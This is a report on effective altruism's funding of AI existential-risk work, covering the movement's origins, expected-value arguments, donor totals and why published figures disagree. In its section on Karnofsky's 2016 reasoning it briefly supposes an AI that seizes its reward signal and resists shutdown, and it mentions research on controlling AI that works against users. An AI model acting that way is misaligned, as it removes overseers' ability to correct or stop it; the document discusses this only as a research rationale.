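# Effective altruism's money for AI existential-risk work: how large it is and whether it shapes public debate

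## What is effective altruism, and why did its donors start paying for work on AI risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It formed in the late 2000s and early 2010s and at first focused mostly on charities that fight disease and poverty in poor countries. Donors linked to it have since paid for much of the non-profit work on AI existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. In 2026 this spending became a political dispute, with Trump administration officials claiming that it manufactures public fear.

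Effective altruism (EA) starts from a moral argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. As AFP's explainer in The Standard (2026) summarizes it, if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. EA is largely an attempt to work out where the money should go, which Singer's argument does not settle. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, relies on a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell, that anti-malaria bed nets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Governments in rich countries, by comparison, will typically spend over $1 million to save a life.

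The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes pandemics as well as AI. These causes are linked by impartiality, the refusal to give someone's interests extra weight because they are nearby or similar to oneself. Impartiality leads people in the movement to care about the very poor in other countries, the nearly ten billion land animals that live and die in US factory farms each year, and people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many people in EA give to malaria charities and don't accept longtermism.

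### The test for choosing a cause

The largest funder in this field now gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When Tuna began their philanthropy in 2011, she interviewed hundreds of experts over a year, and many told her to fund whatever she was passionate about. Forbes India reports that she ignored this advice because donors are mostly wealthy and healthy, and those who follow their passions will miss the problems of people who are neither.

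Her search grew into Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It compares whole causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability before it looks at any charity. Coefficient Giving (2025), in the announcement of its new name, defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and it matters because an extra dollar should go further where few others are spending. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can add to progress.

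Lead poisoning is an easy case for the test. Around a million deaths a year are attributable to it, yet it drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy before Coefficient Giving set up a dedicated fund. There was also evidence that intervention works. After Bangladesh's food regulator acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

Donors have no death toll or follow-up study for an AI catastrophe, so they have to rely on judgement to apply the same test. The most important judgement was Holden Karnofsky's, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and was by then leading Open Philanthropy.

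On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but he saw two ways they could be globally catastrophic. Someone could misuse the technology, or a capable system could pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers failed to foresee. His impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

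He found the problem neglected, with only a few organisations working on it. Most were connected to EA and had little overlap with mainstream machine-learning research. He knew of no private funder on a similar scale except Elon Musk, whose time and money were by then going to OpenAI.

His biggest reservation had long been whether work on AI risk could make a difference. Transformative AI might be more than a century off, and work on it in 2016 "could easily be futile". Concrete technical problems helped persuade him. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might, if it became capable enough, seize control of the signal and resist anyone who tried to shut it down. Researchers could study that problem before such a system existed. He also thought that paying for more people to enter the field would have some value even if their first projects failed. This approach,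 known as field-building, explains why so much of the later money went to fellowships and new organisations.

### How a tiny probability takes over the sum

"Importance" here is based on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. If an outcome is big enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh a near-certain good.

The best-known version comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each lives about a century, that makes 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives, and extinction would prevent all of them. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (one in a hundred million) is then worth a hundred million lives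 (10^16 ÷ 10^8). Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

At $5,500 per life saved, a million dollars spent on bed nets saves about 180 people. On Bostrom's figures, the same million spent on preventing extinction does more good if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one part in 55 trillion.

The standard objection to this step is that nobody could tell a reduction of that size from no reduction at all. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism, in which decisions give too much weight to small probabilities of astronomical gain. Any project with a large enough imagined payoff would take priority over every ordinary good deed, and the result would depend on a guess that no evidence can check. Bostrom himself offers prioritizing existential risk as a rule of thumb and says it has no absolute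 validity.

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, accepts the method but disputes how much is at stake. He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, a figure that people worried about extinction often give, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably will not last much longer than that.

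If a project cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, the chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v, regardless of how large the risk is. Even eliminating this century's risk adds no more than v, the value of one century of human life, which is large but not astronomical. Thorstad also considers cases in which later centuries are worth more than the present one. If value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth still gains less than five times the value of the present century.

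Thorstad's opponents reply that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is weak. Anyone who funds AI safety on Bostrom's grounds and also believes that extinction is a serious prospect needs to believe this hypothesis too.

This weakens the case for AI work. If a century is worth ten billion lives and the risk is 20%, the million dollars now has to lower the probability of extinction by about one part in 275 million to match the nets. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the figure is about one part in 44 million. Those reductions are still small, so a person can favour AI work without longtermism. But they are large enough that somebody has to argue that grants do reduce the danger by that much.

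Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, does not set its budget with one such calculation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that most attempts to compare animals, living people and humanity's future in a single unit end in all-or-nothing answers. Coefficient Giving instead divides its money according to how much weight it puts on each underlying worldview. Karnofsky's case in 2016 rested on expected value, and he said he was interested in unlikely scenarios with very high stakes. But he used a probability of one in ten over two decades, so his argument did not depend on tiny probabilities.

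### How AI became a priority

The worry about thinking machines is much older than EA. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines would at some stage take control. From the 2000s, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. An online community known as the rationalists grew up around him and came to share many members and ideas with EA. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers.

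In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. According to the group's *What is effective altruism?*, the phrase "effective altruism" dates from 2012, when people from Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and needed a name for what they were doing. Tuna and Moskovitz met GiveWell in 2011, while setting up their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the two organisations began a joint project to look beyond proven health charities, started exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013, and renamed the project Open Philanthropy in 2014. It separated from GiveWell in 2017.

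Karnofsky doubted the case for AI risk at first. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls hearing about the idea in 2007 and asking why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that they had good reasons not to be. After seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, hearing reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico and getting to know AI researchers, he concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and made it a major priority in 2016.

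He sought some outside criticism of the decision. His team asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined. He listed the risk of an "echo chamber" made up of his closest advisers and the EA community among his reservations.

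Another of Karnofsky's reservations concerned publicity. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation. He worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have "incentives to attract as much attention as possible". Much of what critics now allege is a risk that the main funder described ten years ago, before it had made most of the grants.

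Tuna took longer to see AI as urgent. She told Stanford PACS, in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that for most of her time as a donor her heart was in global health. She came to feel the urgency as the technology advanced, and because she trusted the colleagues closest to it.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives a rival history in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, arguing that AI was the plan from the beginning and that the focus on poverty was meant to attract the public. Some quotations support her. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs global poverty for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that only "sending money to Africa" could serve as EA's public face. These are good evidence about some influential early members, several of whom plainly wanted to keep AI out of EA's publicity, but much weaker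 evidence about the donors. The man who steered the largest fortune was publicly unconvinced about AI risk for years, and the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health.

In 2022 the movement lost another of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He had said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. EA had grown steadily until the collapse and spent several years recovering. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by its own account for a different reason. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders mistook it for the staff of a single foundation when it was advising more and more other donors. Its older grant records are under the name Open Philanthropy.

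### Who counts as an EA donor

A handful of names recur in any account of the money:

- Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, almost always on Coefficient Giving's recommendation.
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Sam Bankman-Fried gave from his FTX fortune until the collapse.
- Elon Musk paid for an early research programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.
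- Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a large gift to the same institute in 2021.

This report calls a donor or fund EA-linked if it identifies with EA, grew out of it, or gives largely on the advice of its organisations. A test based only on what donors call themselves would be too narrow to be useful, because it could exclude Tuna, who prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". She and Moskovitz qualify because they give largely on the advice of EA organisations. Musk and Buterin are borderline because they paid for work on AI risk but don't clearly meet any of the three conditions.

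The rule covers money, not belief. A researcher on an EA-linked grant may share the donor's philosophy or may only have needed a salary. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that EA has no leader or spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it. Many people who work on AI safety reject the EA label, though it is hard to say how many because EA has no membership roll. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA. But AFP counts him as a key figure in its early days, and his brother-in-law is Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

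How much money there is and what it has caused are separate questions, though people arguing about it in public tend to treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. A large sum could leave public opinion unchanged, and even a small one could have changed a good deal if it arrived early, when the field was nearly empty.

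## How much money is there, and who gives it?

EA-linked donors gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounted for roughly 70% of the 2025 total. These sums cover all AI safety work, because donors rarely report how much goes to work on existential risk.

### What Coefficient Giving has committed

The best figures for the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, come from its president, Emily Oehlsen, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and more than double that, $351 million, in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September Oehlsen expected the year's total to exceed $1 billion, about six times the 2024 total.

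Oehlsen says the money goes to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Technical AI safety is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend and on detecting when they don't. Security in this field usually means protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. She doesn't list policy work, but she also doesn't say that the sums exclude it.

Coefficient pays for policy work. Oehlsen says in the same post that it has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for projects that include policy, law and international coordination. If those grants fall outside her figures, Coefficient gave more than $351 million to AI work in 2025. Its public database can't confirm this because it omits some grants. It lists $324.3 million in 2025 grants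 from the main AI fund, less than Oehlsen's total. It is safest to treat $351 million as a minimum.

She counts biosecurity separately. It received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first eight months or so of 2026.

The jump in 2026 was far from certain at the start of the year. In March, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically, as some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient was predicting in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would give about $1 billion for AI.

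Oehlsen gives two main reasons for hurrying. She thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. She also expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be big enough to use their money well. Berger thinks AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection and that it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

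Coefficient also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million.

Individual grants have become much larger. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, now one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

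Recipients will spend some of this money after the year in which Coefficient commits it. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, got $68 million for three years, or about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, got more than $70 million for two years. In a year with many long grants, total commitments therefore overstate annual spending.

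### How much more could it give?

Coefficient says its main limit is staff time. Muehlhauser expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

One commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may be short of money because, for example, it wants donors other than Coefficient, it is waiting for someone to review its request, or its extra spending would do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. His answer is plausible, but it also means the commenter was partly right, since Coefficient is choosing to hold back some money that would do good.

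Moskovitz and Tuna could keep giving at this rate for a long time. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures. A billion dollars a year is just under 5% of the combined total of roughly $21 billion.

Some of their wealth comes from AI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy. They also gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, but neither they nor their foundation owns a share of OpenAI.

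Other donors supplied over $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount. That money was for all causes, and much of it went to funds for lead poisoning and economic growth. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient advises dozens of other funders on AI, some with billions to give. Coefficient therefore influences more AI money than it commits.

Coefficient Giving has also begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The foundation announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). It could cover hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Grants remain Coefficient's main way of giving.

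### The other donors

The fullest current list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public. Manifund is also one of the smaller funders. The table combines the bulletin's November 2026 figures with Oehlsen's for Coefficient. "Est." marks an estimate, and a dash means there is no usable figure.

| Donor or fund ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | EA-linked? |
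|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (its forecast) | yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | about 30 (est.) | 60 | 200 (est., from an old target) | yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 41 | 35 | 64 (main round) | yes |
| Macroscopic | – | 30 | up to 100 (its plan) | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | 45 (its forecast) | yes |
| BlueDot Impact | – | under 0.1 | 11 (est.) | yes |
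| Manifund | – | 6 | 8 (est.) | yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 5–6 | 1.2 | 4 (est.) | yes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 (its plan) | borderline |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | 15 (est.) | 40 (est.) | borderline |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | 10 (est.) | borderline |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | 10 | 20 (est.) | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 (est.) | no |

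Longview mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on part-time evaluators to recommend grants. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit and early investor in Anthropic, works on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare. BlueDot Impact trains people for careers in AI safety and began giving grants on a large scale in 2026.

Some entries include money for other causes. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of SFF's grants that year, about $30 million, went to AI. Macroscopic's figures also include some giving to animal welfare.

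The borderline funds support many of the same kinds of organisation but don't clearly meet the test for an EA link. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A former BlackRock portfolio manager runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the German technology investor Jan Beckers pays for the GTR fund. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* observed that being "an EA funder" is not binary. Leaving out the borderline funds would reduce the 2025 total by only $15 million.

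With them, the EA-linked total for 2025 is $498 million, and Coefficient's share is 70%. Manifund uses a higher figure for Coefficient, $409 million, because it adds together two of Coefficient's funds in the public database, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. That raises Coefficient's share to 74%. Including Schmidt Sciences in the total lowers either share by about one percentage point.

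The 2026 column is much less reliable. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, but has published no total for 2026. In July, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for the full year by doubling the rise in the lifetime total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down.

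Forecasts can also be too low. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The $1.6 billion figure for all EA-linked donors could easily be off by a couple of hundred million dollars, even if Coefficient reaches its $1 billion.

Much of SFF's increase came from Moskovitz, who was already the largest donor in the field. He supplied $29 million of the round and Tallinn $34 million, the first time SFF had run a round for more than one funder. Both men have also promised money to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools several donors' money and pays outside evaluators to recommend grants. Moskovitz's money is in Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons, so an organisation with grants from all three has backers that are less independent than they appear.

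The July bulletin's compiler noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. The growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the field's oldest small funds, shrank during the boom. It began in 2017 and mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. The fund closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

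### Donors outside effective altruism

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is likely to be the second-largest donor in 2026. It has no clear link to EA. Its "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. By November it had not published a list of them, so Manifund's figure of $250 million for the full year is a rough guess.

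Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, committed $10 million to 27 academic projects on AI safety in 2025. Most of its other AI work aims to speed up the technology or find beneficial uses for it.

If these estimates hold, the two will provide about 15% of the money for AI safety in 2026, up from 2% in 2025. Most of that increase comes from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

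### Two fortunes from cryptocurrency

The table leaves out two large sources from earlier years, the FTX Future Fund and a gift from Vitalik Buterin. Totals of EA money often include them, but both came from cryptocurrency, so the headline sums differ from what organisations could spend.

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Its main funding areas included AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to more than 260 grants and investments.

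In November 2022 the FTX exchange collapsed. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. It had already paid some recipients, and the managers of the bankrupt exchange began recovering money for its customers. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to hand over about $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX and its foundation that year.

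Lists of FTX grants can therefore include money that never arrived or that recipients later returned. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a critical investigation, credits Longview with $17.9 million from the Future Fund. That figure needs checking against how much Longview received and kept. The Future Fund grants in Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, need the same check because the database draws on an archived copy of the fund's website.

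Buterin's gift raises a different problem. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Its creators had sent him a large share of the supply without his asking. The gift is usually valued at $665.8 million, a figure that also appears in the online wiki *Longtermist Funders* and is more than all the donors in the table combined gave in 2025.

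The $665.8 million figure values the tokens at the market price around the time of the gift. Selling that many tokens would probably drive the price down, so the institute could have received far less, or more if it had waited for the price to rise. The figure should not be counted as a cash grant, because only the sale proceeds would show how much the institute had to spend.

Buterin's gift can have a large effect on a running total. Its nominal value is almost a quarter of the $2.8 billion that Manifund's *Announcing Trace* (2026) gave for all the AI safety funding in the database, going back to 2003. The institute's recent grants to others are modest, with eight in 2025 totaling $7.1 million, though it also spends money on its own campaigns and policy work.

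Critics of EA use larger totals. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. That total includes left-of-centre political causes and lobbying, so it isn't comparable to estimates of funding for AI existential-risk work.

### How large is it next to other money?

Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. Based on these rounded figures, AI safety's share of the total rose from about a quarter to about a third.

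Giving to global health has grown as well, so AI has not crowded it out, at least so far. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient and Good Ventures set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026, so these charities and AI safety will each receive about a billion dollars this year. The two funders have committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria.

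The gap is much wider between EA-linked giving and philanthropy that addresses AI's current harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The largest joint effort of this kind is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, labour, culture and security, an average of $100 million a year. Coefficient's total is $351 million for 2025 and ten times the coalition's yearly average for 2026. Foundations also make grants on these subjects outside the coalition, so the real gap is smaller, though probably still large.

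The imbalance dates back to at least 2017. That year, according to Observer, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to help launch a fund for research on bias, accountability and AI in the public interest. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit the same year.

Much AI philanthropy has little to do with any kind of harm from AI. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to screen vaccine candidates and to help health workers and farmers. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori have donated computing power worth $108 million to universities and non-profits for research. Each of these sums is larger than what any EA-linked donor except Coefficient gave to AI work in 2025.

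All these sums are tiny next to what companies spend on AI. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of the increase is for AI data centres and their chips. EA-linked donors expect to give AI safety about $1 for every $460 of these companies' planned spending.

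Donors' funding has risen slightly relative to the companies' capital spending, from 0.12% in 2025 to about 0.22% in 2026. The comparison shows how few resources safety researchers outside the companies have compared with the industry they study, but it is a weaker guide to influence. Public argument costs far less than a data centre, and $1.6 billion would pay for a great deal of it if donors chose to spend it that way.

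## How is the money counted, and why do the totals disagree?

No public record covers all the money that EA-linked donors give to AI safety. People who publish totals combine partial records, and they differ in which donors, years and kinds of work they include. Published figures for Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending on AI safety range from $28 million to $168 million, and each is reasonable for what it counts.

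### Where the numbers come from

Most counts begin with the lists of grants that funders publish. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists each grant's recipient, amount and usually a sentence on its purpose. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the list offered "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work". Coefficient was advising more donors besides Good Ventures, and it generally leaves their grants off the list to avoid taking credit for them. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024.

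Tax returns are a partial check on these lists. Most US non-profits file a public yearly return, Form 990, which shows their income, spending and larger grants to other organisations. But the returns arrive late, because a non-profit whose financial year ends in December has until May to file and can extend that to November. Its return for 2025 may not appear until the end of 2026. The public copy also leaves out the names of a charity's donors, unless the charity is a private foundation, so anyone who wants to know who funded a group has to search the returns of possible funders.

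Volunteers in and around EA do much of the counting. The best documented of their tallies is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first posted in 2023 and updated in January 2025. He picked out the AI safety grants from the main funders' grant databases and removed the overlaps he knew about. Manifund's funder bulletin covers 2025 and 2026 in a similar way, filling gaps with announcements, job adverts and guesses. Tallies like these often borrow numbers from one another. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* states that it did not vet its sources and took many figures at face value.

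Critics use the same sources. Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic* contains the first big total from the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She took her data from the funders' own websites, a grants portal called OpenBook and a list of donations maintained by Vipul Naik, a mathematician and member of the EA community, according to Longterm Wiki. So the two sides mostly agree on the individual grants, and their totals differ because they disagree about what to include.

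### How money goes missing or gets counted twice

A database usually enters a grant in full in the year the funder approves it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese's chart puts all of it in 2021, although the centre would have had about $2.2 million a year to spend. Grants of this size are one reason the funder's yearly totals vary so much. McAleese counted the FTX Future Fund's grants only up to 1 August 2022, because recipients had to return many of the later ones after the bankruptcy. That left about $32 million for AI safety, and he warns that even this may be too high.

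Regranting, when one funder gives money to another that then makes grants with it, can cause the same dollars to be counted twice. Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million in 2023 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made about $4.3 million of AI safety grants that year. McAleese subtracts the transfer to avoid counting some of those dollars twice. Public funding can overlap with philanthropy in the same way. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Manifund's bulletin still contains some double counting, such as Coefficient's grants to BlueDot Impact, but its compiler doesn't expect this to change the overall picture. That seems right, because the known overlaps are worth millions of dollars, while the disputed totals differ by hundreds of millions.

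Grants that serve several causes are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy once considered a single request from the Future of Life Institute that covered both AI conferences and a campaign against nuclear weapons. Sometimes the recipient decides the purpose after the grant is made. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large US research institute, $6 million to spend at its president's discretion, and he assigned it to RAND's centre for technology and security policy.

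When a fund supports several causes, whoever compiles the total has to estimate how much went to AI. A table for 2024, posted in a comment under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, counts $13.2 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $19.86 million as AI safety funding. Manifund's figure for the same fund and year is $41 million. Different estimates of AI's share can't explain that gap, because $41 million is more than the table's total for the whole fund. The table probably covers only one of the fund's grant rounds.

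Tax returns don't always show who funded a grant or which group it was meant for. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends where the money should go, but legally the charity makes the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, has such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation's tax return doesn't match each grant to the donor who recommended it, so a search for Jaan Tallinn's name would turn up little. When Tallinn supported the Safe AI Forum with $580,000, the legal recipient was FAR AI, a separate non-profit, so someone working from tax returns would credit the wrong group.

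Political money is the hardest to trace, because some of it goes through 501(c)(4)s, US non-profits that may lobby and take part in politics without publicly naming their donors. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, is a 501(c)(4). A foundation that gives to such a group has to list the grant on its own tax return, but an individual's gift does not have to be made public, so any total for EA-linked political spending is a minimum.

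Grants to AI companies also complicate the totals. The hardest case is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI when it was still a non-profit laboratory. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a long argument within the field about this grant. Some people say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the danger worse. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both sides could agree that the grant was for AI and still disagree about whether to count it in a total for AI safety.

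Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is an investment, not a donation, even if the returns go to philanthropy. McAleese likewise leaves out the $7 billion or more that Anthropic had raised from investors. He estimates what safety research cost inside DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by multiplying the number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. His estimate is about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, and he reports it separately from donors' grants.

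The largest errors come from mistaking what a total covers. McAleese counts work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Other totals are not limited in this way. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that "six EA-aligned grantmakers" deployed $1.25 billion in 2025. That sum almost certainly includes money for malaria, farmed animals and other causes, since Coefficient alone directed over $1 billion to all its causes that year. EA-linked donors gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025, so quoting the $1.25 billion as AI money overstates the amount by a factor of about 2.5.

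### One donor's 2024, counted four ways

Coefficient committed about $50 million to "technical AI safety research projects" in 2024, according to Berger's report on that year. This figure is sometimes mistaken for an outsider's estimate of Coefficient's AI safety spending, but it covers only those projects. Berger thought the amount was too little and said the funder was playing catch-up.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives the other low figure, $28 million for technical work. It is based on a few hours' work in the database in October 2024, with grants sorted mostly by name. Two months of the year remained, and Open Philanthropy had not yet posted some of the grants it had approved, so the $28 million is compatible with the $50 million figure.

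| Figure for 2024 | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million | An outsider, in October | Technical AI safety grants published so far |
| About $50 million | Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety research projects, whole year |
| $63.6 million | An outsider, after the year ended | AI safety grants in the public database |
| $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |

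The $63.6 million is in the same comment table as the 2024 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It is higher than Open Philanthropy's own $50 million even though the database is incomplete, most likely because the database's AI category also includes policy work. For example, the category includes $580,236 for Good Ancestors, which campaigns in Australia for measures against catastrophic risks.

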